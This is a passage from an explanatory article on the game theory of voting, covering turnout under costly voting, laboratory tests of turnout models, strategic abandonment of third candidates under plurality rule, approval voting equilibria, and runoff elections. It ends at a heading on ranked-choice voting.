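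Merlo and Palfrey compare two other explanations. In expressive models, the D in the formula is the satisfaction people get from voting, whether from civic duty or from supporting their side. D can account for any level of turnout, but it can't by itself explain why turnout depends on how close a race is. In ethical models, each voter follows the rule that would be best for their side if everyone on that side followed it. These voters don't consider whether their own vote will matter, so they aren't tempted to leave voting to others.

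People may also abstain because they know less than other voters, even when voting is free, but explaining this requires a model with private information about the candidates.

### Costly voting gives weight to strong preferences

If everyone has to vote, 51% who slightly prefer A will outvote 49% who desperately want B. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that this result can reverse when voting is voluntary and costly. People with more at stake will accept a higher cost to vote, so more of them turn out. In a large election, the winner is the candidate whose supporters would benefit more in total.

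The model has two candidates and an electorate of uncertain size. Each voter supports A with probability λ and B with probability 1 − λ. On average, A's supporters value a win at v_A and B's supporters value a win at v_B. Each voter's cost of voting is private and unrelated to their preferences.

The proof begins with an "underdog effect", in which a vote for the side that expects fewer votes is more likely to matter. A vote that breaks a tie is equally useful to both sides, but the underdog is more likely to be exactly one vote short.

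If costs are uniformly distributed, a voter's probability of voting is proportional to how much they care multiplied by the chance that their vote matters. Writing P_A and P_B for those chances, with the ½ included, gives:

(expected votes for A) / (expected votes for B) = [λv_A / ((1 − λ)v_B)] × (P_A / P_B).

The underdog effect can narrow the lead of the side with more at stake, but cannot reverse it. Suppose A's supporters have more at stake in total, so the first ratio on the right is greater than 1, but A does not expect more votes than B. The underdog effect then makes P_A at least as large as P_B. The right-hand side is therefore greater than 1, so A must expect more votes than B, which contradicts the assumption.

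Krishna and Morgan give an example with an average of 100 eligible voters. Two-thirds support A and value a win at ⅓, one-third support B and value a win at 1, and voting costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and ⅓. B's supporters have more at stake in total, by a ratio of three to two. In equilibrium, about 10% of A's supporters and 25% of B's vote, so B can expect 8.4 votes to A's 6.4. With so few votes, luck matters a lot, and B wins only about 70% of the time. B's chance of winning approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

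The result does not require uniform costs. In a large election, only people with very low costs vote, so the result depends on how common such costs are. It therefore relies heavily on the assumption that costs are unrelated to preferences. If very low costs were half as common among B's supporters as among A's, perhaps because B's supporters lived further from polling stations, their interests would count for half as much.

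The published version of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) identifies conditions on the distributions of values, costs and electorate sizes that guarantee the result, and shows that it can fail without them. Requiring a larger majority also changes the result. According to the 2012 version, if A needs twice as many votes as B to win, the election gives the preferences of B's supporters four times as much weight as those of A's supporters.

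### Testing the turnout model in the laboratory

Real voters' costs and benefits are hard to measure, so economists have tested these models in laboratories, where they can set both. In an early series of experiments, Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans gave all participants the same cost of voting. Turnout began at about half and fell to a quarter or less over 20 rounds. These results are hard to interpret because the game has many equilibria, with turnout from near zero to near 100%.

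*The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) avoided this problem by giving participants different, private costs, chosen so that the game had only one equilibrium. Levine and Palfrey ran elections with 3, 9, 27 and 51 voters. In close elections, one side had one more member than the other, and in lopsided elections it had twice as many. Each member of the winning side received 105 points and each member of the losing side 5, while a tie gave everyone 55. The cost of voting was losing a bonus for abstaining, which the computer drew at random between 0 and 55 points for each person. The instructions did not mention voting or elections.

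The table compares equilibrium turnout with the turnout observed in 1,500 of these elections. The observed rates come from Merlo and Palfrey. The equilibrium rates come from Llavador and Oxoby (2016), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, who reproduce them with the headings for close and lopsided elections swapped.

| Voters | Split | Number of elections | Smaller side: predicted | Smaller side: observed | Larger side: predicted | Larger side: observed |
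|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6–3 | 450 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 9 | 5–4 | 450 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 27 | 18–9 | 200 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 27 | 14–13 | 200 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 51 | 34–17 | 100 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| 51 | 26–25 | 100 | 24% | 39% | 23% | 36% |

The model predicts the pattern well. The smaller side voted at a higher rate in every row, and turnout was higher in close elections than in lopsided ones of the same size. Turnout also generally fell as the electorate grew, although it was almost the same in close elections with 27 and 51 voters. With three voters, the model predicts that the two-person majority will vote more often than the lone opponent, as in the worked example at low costs.

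Turnout levels fit the predictions less well. Turnout was close to the prediction with nine voters but far above it with 51. In elections with three voters, the majority voted less often than predicted.

Levine and Palfrey explain these gaps using quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them, and take others' mistakes into account. Errors raise turnout when only a small minority should vote, because most of the possible mistakes are then unnecessary votes, and lower it when most people should vote.

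This can also produce substantial turnout in very large elections, even though a single vote is unlikely to matter. Under Merlo and Palfrey's estimates of error size and the range of costs, about 26% of people would vote even if they had no chance of affecting the result. Real voters might not keep making this mistake, since the cost of a trip to the polls is easy to notice.

Even the close fit for nine voters may depend on how the experiment is run. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan. Before learning their actual cost of voting, participants had to name the highest cost at which they would vote. Again, the smaller side voted more often and turnout was higher in close elections. But turnout was above the equilibrium predictions in every case: 52% for the smaller side and 42%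 for the larger in lopsided elections, and 59% and 52% in close ones.

Random errors can pull turnout in this game towards 50% but not beyond it, so they don't fully explain these results. Kuo and Wang found that people on the smaller side were more likely to vote after previous wins and ties on that side, while people on the larger side were not. They suggest that people get extra satisfaction from an upset, and estimate it to be worth about 17 points on top of the usual 100-point gain from winning. The larger side then has to vote more often.

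Merlo and Palfrey used Levine and Palfrey's data to compare the different explanations of turnout. They fitted each model without telling it the maximum cost of voting, then checked how well it recovered the true value, which was 0.55 if the gain from winning is 1:

| Model | Estimated maximum cost |
|---|---|
| Voters care only about affecting the result | 0.57 |
| Altruistic | 0.59 |
| Expressive | 0.84 |
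| Ethical | 5.90 |

All four models could reproduce overall turnout, but the ethical model could do so only with voting costs set more than ten times too high, because it otherwise predicts that nearly everyone will vote. The estimates of altruism and of the satisfaction from voting were both statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of the maximum cost in the expressive model was also imprecise, so the test does not rule that model out.

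The ethical model did worst in the laboratory, but anonymous students playing for points may have little reason to feel a civic duty. Field evidence favours the ethical model. Merlo and Palfrey cite studies by Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro of local referendums on alcohol sales in Texas, in which this model reproduced most features of the data. The model in which voters care only about affecting the result predicted turnout quite well, but it predicted much closer results than those that occurred.

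## Why do strategic voters abandon third candidates in large plurality elections?

With two candidates, a voter only has to decide whether the chance of a tie is worth the effort of voting. With three, the voter also has to consider which two candidates might tie. Someone whose favourite is in third place may do better by voting for their second choice, even when voting takes no effort and everyone votes, as the models below assume.

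We can follow one example through the whole theory:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 25% | B | A | C |
| 45% | C | A and B equally | – |

If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with 45%, even though the other 55% rank C last. Suppose A's and B's supporters value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 6 and C at 0, while C's supporters value C at 10 and the others at 0.

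### What is a vote worth?

As in the turnout models, a vote for candidate i is worth half the difference between the voter's utilities, u_i − u_j, if it breaks or creates a tie for first place with a rival j. The two situations are about equally likely in a large electorate, so together they are worth p_ij(u_i − u_j), where p_ij is the probability that i and j tie for first. Compared with abstaining, the value of a vote for i is therefore

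the sum of p_ij × (u_i − u_j) over all rivals j.

This leaves out three-way ties. In *Everything Is Uncertain and Uncertainty Is Everything*, Myatt and Fisher (2002) list every kind of tie and near-tie and find that the three-way ones become negligible as the electorate grows.

For one of B's supporters, a vote for B is worth 10p_BC + 4p_AB, and a vote for A is worth 6p_AC − 4p_AB. The voter should therefore stay with B if

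10p_BC + 8p_AB > 6p_AC.

More generally, let v be the value of the second choice as a fraction of the value of the first, with the last choice at 0. Here v is 0.6. B's supporters should switch to A if v is above the cutoff

(p_BC + 2p_AB) / (p_AC + 2p_AB).

Only the ratios between the probabilities of the different ties matter, because the voter's question is, as Myatt and Fisher put it, "Who will I be pivotal between supposing I am pivotal?" If every tie became a thousand times less likely, the cutoff would stay the same.

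### Beliefs that fit the result

The pivot probabilities depend on how everyone votes, and how everyone votes depends on the pivot probabilities. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, look for beliefs and ballots that fit each other. Their voting equilibrium has two conditions:

- Each voter casts the ballot with the highest value, given the pivot probabilities.
- If i has fewer votes than j, voters consider a close race between i and any other candidate k far less likely than one between j and k. Formally, p_ik ≤ ε × p_jk, and this has to be possible for every positive ε, however small.

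In *Approval Voting*, Weber compares these beliefs to market prices, which both summarise demand and help create it. Myerson and Weber prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

Sincere voting is not an equilibrium in the example. A has more votes than B, so voters must consider a B–C tie far less likely than an A–C tie. An A–B tie for first is even less likely, because C is ahead of both. For B's supporters, 6p_AC is then larger than all the terms on the other side combined, so they all switch to A.

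The example has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who receives votes | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 55% | 0% | 45% | A |
| B and C | 0% | 55% | 45% | B |
| All three, with A and B tied | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | C |

The first row results from B's supporters switching to A. A and C are now the top two, so the most likely tie by far is between them, and nobody wants to change their vote. The second row works the same way with A and B exchanged. A's supporters vote for B because everyone regards B as C's only serious rival, even though A has more supporters than B. These are Duvergerian equilibria, in which only two candidates receive votes. There is no such equilibrium between A and B, because C's supporters don't care which of them wins and have nothing to gain by leaving C.

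In the third row, one in twelve of A's supporters votes for B, which gives A and B equal vote shares. The second condition then puts no limit on the ratio of p_AC to p_BC, so voters may believe that a B–C tie is 10/6 times as likely as an A–C tie. At that ratio, A's supporters are indifferent between voting for A and voting for B, so exactly one in twelve can switch in equilibrium. B's supporters still vote for B, and C wins. The strategic votes move in the wrong direction, from the stronger of C's opponents to the weaker.

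In Myerson and Weber's example, three groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the voters. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidates favored by the two smaller groups tie for second, so sincere voting is an equilibrium.

### How much less likely is a tie with the third candidate?

The second condition requires some ties to be "far less likely" than others but leaves the reason unexplained. Myerson provided a way to calculate the probabilities in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1998). In a Poisson game, the number of voters is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean n. When n = 1,000, the number is usually between about 940 and 1,060.

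The calculation is easier if the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution, because the candidates' totals are then independent. If the mean is 1,000 voters and each votes for A with probability 0.30, A's total follows a Poisson distribution with mean 300, whatever B and C receive. If there were exactly 1,000 voters, every extra vote for A would mean one fewer for B or C.

Suppose that two candidates have expected shares a and b. The probability that both get exactly k votes is

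[e^(−na)(na)^k / k!] × [e^(−nb)(nb)^k / k!].

This is largest when k is about n√(ab), the geometric mean of the two expected totals. Adding the probabilities for all values of k gives a total that shrinks like

e^(−n(√a − √b)²),

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The coefficient of n in the exponent, −(√a − √b)², is the magnitude of the tie. The magnitude theorem, from Myerson's *Large Poisson Games* (1997), is a general result about the rate at which probabilities fall to zero as the expected number of voters grows. In effect, an event becomes unlikely at the same exponential rate as its most likely outcome. As Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, explain, an event with a lower magnitude than another becomes infinitely less likely by comparison.

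We can apply this to sincere voting in the example, with 1,000 expected voters:

| Tie for first place | Most likely votes for each | Expected votes for the other candidate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 367 | 250 | −15.2 |
| B and C | 335 | 300 | −29.2 |
| A and B | 323 | 450 | −30.5 |

The square-root formula gives the probability of a tie for first only if the other candidate's expected total is below the tied score. This is true in the first two rows of the table but not in the third. For A and B, the formula gives an exponent of only −2.3, because they could easily tie at about 274 votes each, but C would normally have far more. For A and B to tie for first, C also has to fall to their level, which is most likely to happen with all three getting about 323 votes. The exponent in the table allows for this.

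An A–C tie is therefore about e^14, or roughly 1.2 million, times as likely as a B–C tie. All of B's supporters should switch to A unless A is worth almost nothing to them. With 10,000 expected voters, an A–C tie is around e^140 times as likely. With 100, it is only roughly five times as likely, and a B supporter who barely prefers A to C would stay with B.

These ratios compare very rare events. Even the A–C tie has only about a 4 in a billion chance of occurring with 1,000 voters, so even a slight fixed preference for voting honestly could outweigh the expected gain from voting strategically. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, replies that voters may care more about elections that affect more people, as in the altruistic model of turnout. This solves the problem when voters are unsure of the candidates' overall support, but not when they know it, because the chance of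 a tie then falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

### Duverger's law as a theorem

In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality elections favour a two-party system, a tendency that became known as Duverger's law. One of his reasons was psychological: supporters of a third party realise they are wasting their votes and switch to the lesser evil. Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, derived a strong version of the law from strategic voting.

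In Palfrey's model, each voter knows their own utilities but not anyone else's. Voters' utilities are independent draws from a distribution everyone knows. Every ranking of the three candidates is possible, the intensity of preferences varies continuously, and nobody votes for their last choice. Voters with the same utilities vote the same way.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, as the electorate grows, the third candidate's share of the vote approaches some level above zero but below the second candidate's share. If anyone ties with the leader, it will almost certainly be the second candidate. Palfrey proves this for a fixed number of voters. In our example, with exactly 1,000 voters, a B–C tie is about e^−14.3 times as likely as an A–C tie, almost the same as in the Poisson game. As this ratio goes to zero, so does the cutoff for the third candidate's supporters, so even those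 who like their second choice only a little switch to it. The third candidate's share then goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument extends to any number of candidates. When the top two are clearly ahead of the rest, everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer.

But the theorem doesn't determine which two candidates lead. In Palfrey's model, there is an equilibrium for each of the three possible leading pairs, much as in the small elections discussed earlier, where voters' beliefs about the serious contenders determined the result. Myerson's *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* (2000) finds plurality equilibria in which voters treat the candidates unequally even in a Condorcet cycle where preferences are perfectly symmetric across candidates.

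The theorem also applies to a single contest, not a whole country. Palfrey notes that Canadian provinces tended to have two main parties each, but not always the same two, so more than two survived nationally. The model leaves out Duverger's second reason for expecting two parties, which is that small parties usually win a smaller share of seats than of votes.

### Can a tie for second place last?

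Palfrey's argument fails if the second and third candidates have equal shares, because neither is then much more likely than the other to rival the leader. He regarded this as a rare exception that required two parties to have exactly the same first-choice support. His example was India, where the Congress Party faced several smaller parties of roughly equal strength.

The political scientist Gary Cox showed in 1994 that voters can create the tie even when it wouldn't arise by chance, if the right fraction of the second candidate's supporters switch to the third, as in the third row of our table. He therefore expected elections to fall into two groups. The ratio of the third candidate's votes to the second's should be close to 0 in a Duvergerian equilibrium and close to 1 when the two tie.

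Myatt and Fisher doubt that the second group exists, because voters would have to know the candidates' support exactly and some would have to desert the stronger challenger for no obvious reason. In the Poisson model, A's supporters in our example are indifferent only if B's expected total is about two votes higher than A's, whether the electorate has a thousand voters or a million. If A is ten votes ahead, an A–C tie is about 16 times as likely as a B–C tie, and all of B's supporters switch to A. If B is ten votes ahead, all of A's supporters switch to B.

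*Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* (Fey 1997) makes this instability the main argument against such equilibria. In Fey's model, voters learn about the candidates' chances from a series of polls, and the trailing candidate loses support. Any small departure from the tie therefore tends to grow until only two candidates have votes.

As in the model of Weigel and colleagues, the first poll can also determine which two candidates remain in contention, even if that poll is wrong. In our example, a first poll that wrongly puts B ahead of A could lead A's supporters to switch to B, and later polls would confirm that they had made the right choice.

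The number of equilibria also depends on what motivates voters. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, assume ethical voters, like those in the turnout models. They find that an election can have either an equilibrium in which everyone votes sincerely or Duvergerian equilibria, but not both.

### What if voters don't know who is third?

Voters in Palfrey's model know the distribution of preferences, so they can predict the vote shares in a large electorate almost exactly. Any tie is therefore extremely unlikely, but some ties are vastly less likely than others.

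Real voters are unsure of the candidates' overall support, and Myatt and Fisher show that this uncertainty changes the calculation. A B–C tie no longer requires a very unlikely result from shares of 30%, 25% and 45%, since it can also happen if B is more popular than the voter thought. The ratio of the pivot probabilities therefore depends on how plausible the voter finds each kind of close race, and it stays finite however large the electorate becomes.

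Suppose one of B's supporters starts with no idea of the candidates' support and then asks 20 people how they will vote. Six say A, five say B and nine say C, the same proportions as in the example. Myatt and Fisher's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.74. This voter's v is only 0.6, so they stay with B even if millions of people are voting. If they ask 100 people and get the same proportions, the cutoff falls to about 0.25, and they switch to A. If they knew the shares exactly, the cutoff would be almost zero.

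The formula also implies that the third candidate's supporters have more reason to switch when the leader moves further ahead and the gap between second and third stays the same. This contradicts a common belief that strategic voting is most attractive in close races. A close race makes any vote more likely to matter, but the choice between candidates depends on the relative probabilities of the different ties for first. As the leader's margin grows, all these ties become less likely, but those involving the third candidate become less likely by a larger factor.

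### Myatt's equilibrium with private information

Myatt and Fisher analyse one voter's decision and take the other votes as given. Myatt's 2007 model adds an equilibrium in which all voters anticipate each other's strategic votes. C's support is fixed, and the remaining voters all want to defeat C but disagree about whether A or B would be better. To win, A or B must attract more than a fraction γ of these remaining voters. In our example, γ is 45/55, or 82%.

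Nobody knows how many people prefer A to B. Each voter has two private clues: their own preference, since it is more likely to be a common one, and a signal, such as the opinions of friends. Two voters can therefore disagree about which challenger is ahead. If C's victory is worth 0, a voter chooses A when

log(u_A / u_B) + b × (estimate of A's popularity relative to B) ≥ 0,

where the estimate is positive if the voter thinks A is the more popular challenger. The first term is the voter's own preference, and b is the weight they give to their beliefs about everyone else's.

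Myatt proves that b has only one equilibrium value, which is positive and finite. Some supporters of the weaker challenger switch, while others stay because they strongly prefer their favourite or wrongly think their favourite is ahead. A few of the stronger challenger's supporters receive misleading signals and switch to the weaker one. The stronger challenger gains overall, but both challengers keep some support.

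To see why desertion stops partway, suppose that γ is 63.5% and that everyone else votes sincerely. A then ties with C only if 63.5% of C's opponents prefer A, and B ties with C only if 36.5% prefer A. A voter with evidence that A is ahead will think the first tie much more likely than the second, and so has a strong reason to vote for A.

Now suppose that others respond strongly to their signals. A small lead in popularity then sends many extra votes to the leading challenger. A might draw level with C if 55% prefer A, and B might draw level if only 45% prefer A. The same evidence distinguishes much less clearly between 55% and 45%, so the voter has less reason to abandon B. The more strategically others vote, the less reason each voter has to do the same, which Myatt calls negative feedback. This differs from the usual bandwagon story, in which each desertion encourages more.

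The result depends on how voters get their information. If they all see the same poll and know that the others have seen it too, they again all support one challenger, provided the poll is precise enough compared with their private information. But if there is no shared signal and each voter's private information becomes nearly perfect, almost everyone votes for the more popular challenger. In our example that would be A, whereas Palfrey's model also allows everyone to settle on B.

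Voters do not have a shared signal in every election. Myatt points out that in the British general election of 1997, pollsters published only 29 constituency-level polls, covering 26 of the 659 constituencies. Most voters had to judge their local race from other evidence.

Myatt's uniqueness result applies only to equilibria in which all voters follow the same rule, both challengers can receive votes, and evidence of a candidate's popularity never counts against that candidate. Without these restrictions, a unanimous vote for either challenger would again be an equilibrium. Myatt excludes such equilibria partly because truth-biased voters would abandon them.

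### The 1970 Senate election in New York

Myatt's main illustration is a race in which two liberals ran against a conservative:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| James Buckley (conservative) | 2,288,190 | 38.8% |
| Richard Ottinger (liberal) | 2,171,232 | 36.8% |
| Charles Goodell (liberal) | 1,434,472 | 24.3% |

Ottinger was the Democratic candidate. Goodell was a Republican whose opposition to the Vietnam War had won him the Liberal Party's nomination. The state's Conservative Party supported Buckley. The two liberals split 61% of the vote, and Buckley won. Ottinger would have won if about one in twelve of Goodell's voters had switched to him.

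Weber thinks elections like this one resemble the equilibrium in which the majority splits and the other two candidates tie for second. But Goodell received 66% as many votes as Ottinger, which is far from both a tie and the complete desertion that Palfrey's theorem predicts.

Partial desertion fits the result better. To beat Buckley, one of the liberal candidates needed 63.5% of the liberal vote, but Ottinger got only 60.2%. Myatt uses his model to infer voters' sincere preferences from these figures. He assumes that a typical supporter of either liberal candidate liked their favourite twice as much as the other, and that each voter had as much information as a private poll of 25 people would provide. On these assumptions, about 53% of liberals preferred Ottinger, so sincere voting would have given him 32% of the whole vote, and strategic voting raised his share to nearly 37%.

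This calculation shows that partial desertion could explain the result, but it can't establish how many people voted strategically. It assumes that everyone who voted for Goodell or Ottinger wanted above all to defeat Buckley, although some of Goodell's voters may have preferred Buckley to a Democrat. Myatt also infers sincere support for Ottinger from his assumptions rather than measuring it. If voters had less information than he assumes, the same result would imply that more liberals sincerely preferred Ottinger and fewer switched to him.

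## Do other ballot rules have better equilibria?

Under plurality, a majority can split its votes because each voter can support only one candidate. Under approval voting, voters can support more than one. The Borda rule with three candidates gives half a point to a voter's second choice. Under negative voting, the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins.

Myerson and Weber compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda rule using a divided majority. In their example, 30% of voters value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0. Another 30% value B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0. The remaining 40% value C at 10 and the others at 0. The first three rows of this table follow *Approval Voting*, and the same reasoning gives the fourth:

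| Rule | Equilibrium results |
|---|---|
| Plurality | A or B beats C by 60% to 40%, or C wins with 40% to 30% each for A and B |
| Approval | A or B wins with 60%, with C on 40% and the other on 30%, or all three get about 40% |
| Borda | All three get about the same number of points |
| Negative | All three get about a third of the votes against |

In the three-way tie under approval voting, a third of A's and B's supporters approve both A and B. An A supporter who also approves B gains 9 if this makes B win instead of C, but loses 1 if it makes B win instead of A. The supporter is indifferent between approving B and not if an A–B tie is nine times as likely as a B–C tie.

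Under the Borda rule, about a third of the majority give their half point to C, to avoid helping their favourite's closest rival. Similarly, under negative voting, not all of the majority vote against C. If they did, only A and B would have a serious chance, so their supporters would start voting against each other's candidate, which would give C a serious chance again.

Of these rules, only plurality has an equilibrium in which C is the sole likely winner. The Borda rule and negative voting have no equilibrium in which a majority candidate is the sole likely winner. Approval voting avoids both problems, although C could still win the three-way tie by luck.

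### Rewarding first places or punishing last places

In the three-candidate scoring rules described earlier, the middle score on a ballot, s, is 0 under plurality, ½ under the Borda rule and 1 under negative voting. If voters think only x and y are serious contenders, they should give 1 point to whichever of the two they prefer and 0 to the other. Myerson (1999) points out in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* that the third candidate, z, then gets the middle score, whatever voters think of z.

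When x and y tie, each averages half a point per voter, and z averages s. If s is less than ½, z is behind, so voters were right to ignore z. Myerson calls these rules "best-rewarding". Under the rules he calls "worst-punishing", s is more than ½, which puts z ahead, so x and y can't be the only contenders.

Myerson's *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* shows that each kind of rule has its own problem. Under best-rewarding rules, voters can ignore a candidate whom everyone likes. In one example, the left and the right each have a corrupt party and an honest party with the same policies, and everyone prefers the honest party on their own side. Plurality still has an equilibrium in which only the corrupt parties get votes, because a vote for an honest party would be wasted.

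Worst-punishing rules prevent this, but they can keep a candidate whom everyone dislikes in contention. Suppose all voters rank z last, half prefer x to y, and half prefer y to x. If everyone casts their negative vote against z, the only close race is between x and y, so voters switch to voting against whichever of those two they like less. But if they all do this, nobody votes against z, and z wins. In equilibrium, each candidate gets about a third of the negative votes, and z has a real chance of winning.

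The rules also differ when preferences form a symmetric cycle, in which a third of the voters rank a over b over c, a third rank b over c over a, and a third rank c over a over b. Under best-rewarding rules, voters can ignore c, in which case a beats b by two to one. They can also ignore a or b instead, so any of the three can win. Negative voting, the Borda rule and approval voting each have an equilibrium in which all three tie. Under approval voting, for example, if voters value their last choice at 0, they approve their second choice when it is worth more than half as much to them as their first.

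The Borda rule and approval voting balance rewarding a voter's favorite candidate against punishing the least favorite. *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* finds that when two of three candidates have the same position, only balanced rules always agree with majority rule in equilibria that treat those two alike. With only two types of voter, approval voting elects the majority's choice in every equilibrium.

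### Laslier's leader rule

An approval voter has to decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives a simple answer, often called the leader rule:

- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.

In Laslier's model, each approval has the same small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. An approval for a trailing candidate x matters only if x is in a close race for first place. In a large electorate, x's opponent in such a race is almost certainly the expected winner, so the voter should approve x only if they prefer x to that candidate. An approval for the expected winner matters most in a close race with the runner-up, so the voter should approve the expected winner only if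 they prefer that candidate to the runner-up.

A voter following the rule never approves one candidate while rejecting another they like better. Without the rule, such ballots can make sense when there are four or more candidates. *Approval Voting* describes a voter who expects a close race either between their first and second choices or between their third and fourth. This voter should approve only their first and third choices.

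In the earlier electorate, 30% rank A over B over C, 25% rank B over A over C, and 45% rank C first. If half of C's supporters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, then A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 52.5% to 47.5% and C by 55% to 45%.

| Voters expect | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to win, with C second | 52.5% | 55% | 45% |
| B to win, with A second | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45% |
| A to win, with B second | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45% |

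B wins in the first row, but A comes second instead of C, whom voters expected. Once voters expect A to come second, A's supporters stop approving B, and A wins. Only the expectations in the last row are correct.

Laslier proves that if an equilibrium has a clear winner and a clear runner-up, the winner is the Condorcet winner. Under the leader rule, every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so those two candidates' approval shares add up to 100%. The winner therefore has more than half, the runner-up has less than half, and the other candidates have even less. Each losing candidate's approval share equals the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the winner, so the winner beats every opponent head-to-head.

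If there is a Condorcet winner with a unique strongest opponent, there is only one equilibrium. Myerson and Weber's example has more equilibria because C's supporters don't care whether A or B wins, whereas Laslier assumes that nobody is indifferent. If there is no Condorcet winner, then whoever is expected to win, a majority prefers some other candidate, so an equilibrium requires a tie for first or second place.

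These results require a large electorate. Laslier cites earlier work with De Sinopoli and Bhaskar Dutta, which showed that in small approval elections even demanding refinements such as Mertens stability do not guarantee that the Condorcet winner wins.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

Approval voting does not always elect the Condorcet winner in large Poisson games, where the number of voters is random. Matías Núñez showed this in *Condorcet consistency of approval voting* (2010), with an example in which a candidate loses despite being the first choice of more than half the voters. Later, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, worked out general conditions for such equilibria. This example meets them:

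| Share of voters | Ranking | Approves |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | a, b, c | a |
| 30% | b, a, c | b |
| 50% | c, a, b | a and c |
| 1% | c, b, a | b and c |

Candidate a wins with 69%, although 51% rank c first. Candidate c gets 51% and b gets 31%.

The leader rule would exclude this result. Since c is second, the 50% who prefer c to a would stop approving a, and the 30% who rank b first would start approving a. Then c would win by 51% to 49%.

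In the Poisson game, however, c's supporters worry more about b, even though b is last. The 50% approve both a and c, so their turnout doesn't affect the gap between the two. For a and c to tie, the ballots for a alone, expected to be 19% of the total, have to equal the ballots for b and c, expected to be 1%. For a and b to tie, the ballots that include a, expected to be 69%, have to equal those that include b, expected to be 31%. With 1,000 expected voters, the square-root formula makes the a–b tie more than 10¹⁶ times as likely, so the 50% keep approving a to stop b.

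The two models therefore disagree because Laslier's recording errors affect each candidate separately, while random turnout affects every candidate on a ballot together, a difference Laslier notes himself. Neither source of uncertainty seems very realistic here. In the example, the chance of an a–b tie is only about 1 in 10³³, and voters who were even slightly unsure of the candidates' overall support would have much better reasons to expect one close race over another.

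### How often does approval voting fail?

Durand and colleagues study equilibria that survive small errors in voters' estimates of the vote shares. With three candidates, these equilibria always have one main contest, and every voter approves exactly one of the two contenders. There are two kinds:

- **Ordinal equilibria** depend only on voters' rankings. As in the example above, the main contest is between the candidates with the most and the fewest votes.
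- **Cardinal equilibria** also depend on how strongly voters feel. Those who rank the third candidate between the two contenders approve that candidate only if they like them enough.

In a later paper that allows voters with the same ranking to differ in how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, Durand and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner wins in at least one approval equilibrium if every ranking has some supporters. In 10,000 randomly generated electorates, only 0.1% of those with a Condorcet winner had an ordinal equilibrium that elected someone else. Under a symmetry assumption about the strength of preferences, cardinal equilibria always elect the Condorcet winner.

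The same assumption guarantees that the approval winner is reasonably popular if there is a Condorcet winner. If each voter values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, voters value the approval winner at more than ½ on average. Under plurality, the average for the winner can be barely above ¼.

Negative voting does much worse. For almost all preferences, Durand and colleagues find no equilibrium. Myerson and Weber proved that one always exists, but they allow voters to hold whatever beliefs would sustain a tie, whereas Durand and colleagues calculate those beliefs from the vote shares.

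They also simulated series of polls in which some voters update their ballots after each poll. When there was a Condorcet winner, that candidate won 99.96% of the time under approval voting, 66.1% under plurality and 49.5% under negative voting. The plurality figure may be too low, because the first poll was random rather than based on voters' preferences. Choosing two of the three candidates at random as the contenders would produce almost the same figure, since the Condorcet winner is in two of the three possible pairs and would win either contest.

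Approval voting did not resolve cycles. When there was no Condorcet winner, the polls settled only 19.3% of the time under approval voting, compared with always under plurality and never under negative voting.

### Runoffs

In a majority runoff, a candidate who gets more than half the votes in the first round wins. Otherwise the top two go to a second round. The second round seems to remove the need to abandon a favourite. In the example with shares of 30%, 25% and 45%, sincere voting sends A and C to the second round, where A wins by 55% to 45%.

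Bouton (2013), in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections*, finds that runoffs also have equilibria in which only two candidates get votes. Suppose that everyone else votes for A or C in the first round. A supporter of B who prefers A to C can't get B into the second round by voting for B, but that vote could leave A just short of a majority and give C a second chance to win. The voter does better by voting for A, to help A win in the first round.

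For a similar reason, sincere voting is not always an equilibrium. Suppose A has 45%, C has 40% and B has 15%, and B's supporters prefer A to C. B is very unlikely to overtake C, but A is close to winning outright. B's supporters can avoid the risk of an upset in the second round by voting for A in the first.

Some countries let a candidate win outright in the first round with less than half the votes. Bouton shows that the Condorcet loser can then win systematically. With a threshold of 40%, for example, C would win with 45% if the majority stayed divided between A and B.

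*Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) proves that large three-candidate runoff elections always have two-candidate equilibria, whatever the distribution of preferences. There may also be an equilibrium in which all three candidates get votes, but not one in which everyone votes sincerely. With ethical voters, Bouton and Ogden find that sincere and two-candidate equilibria never coexist under either majority runoff or plurality.

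### Ranked-choice voting

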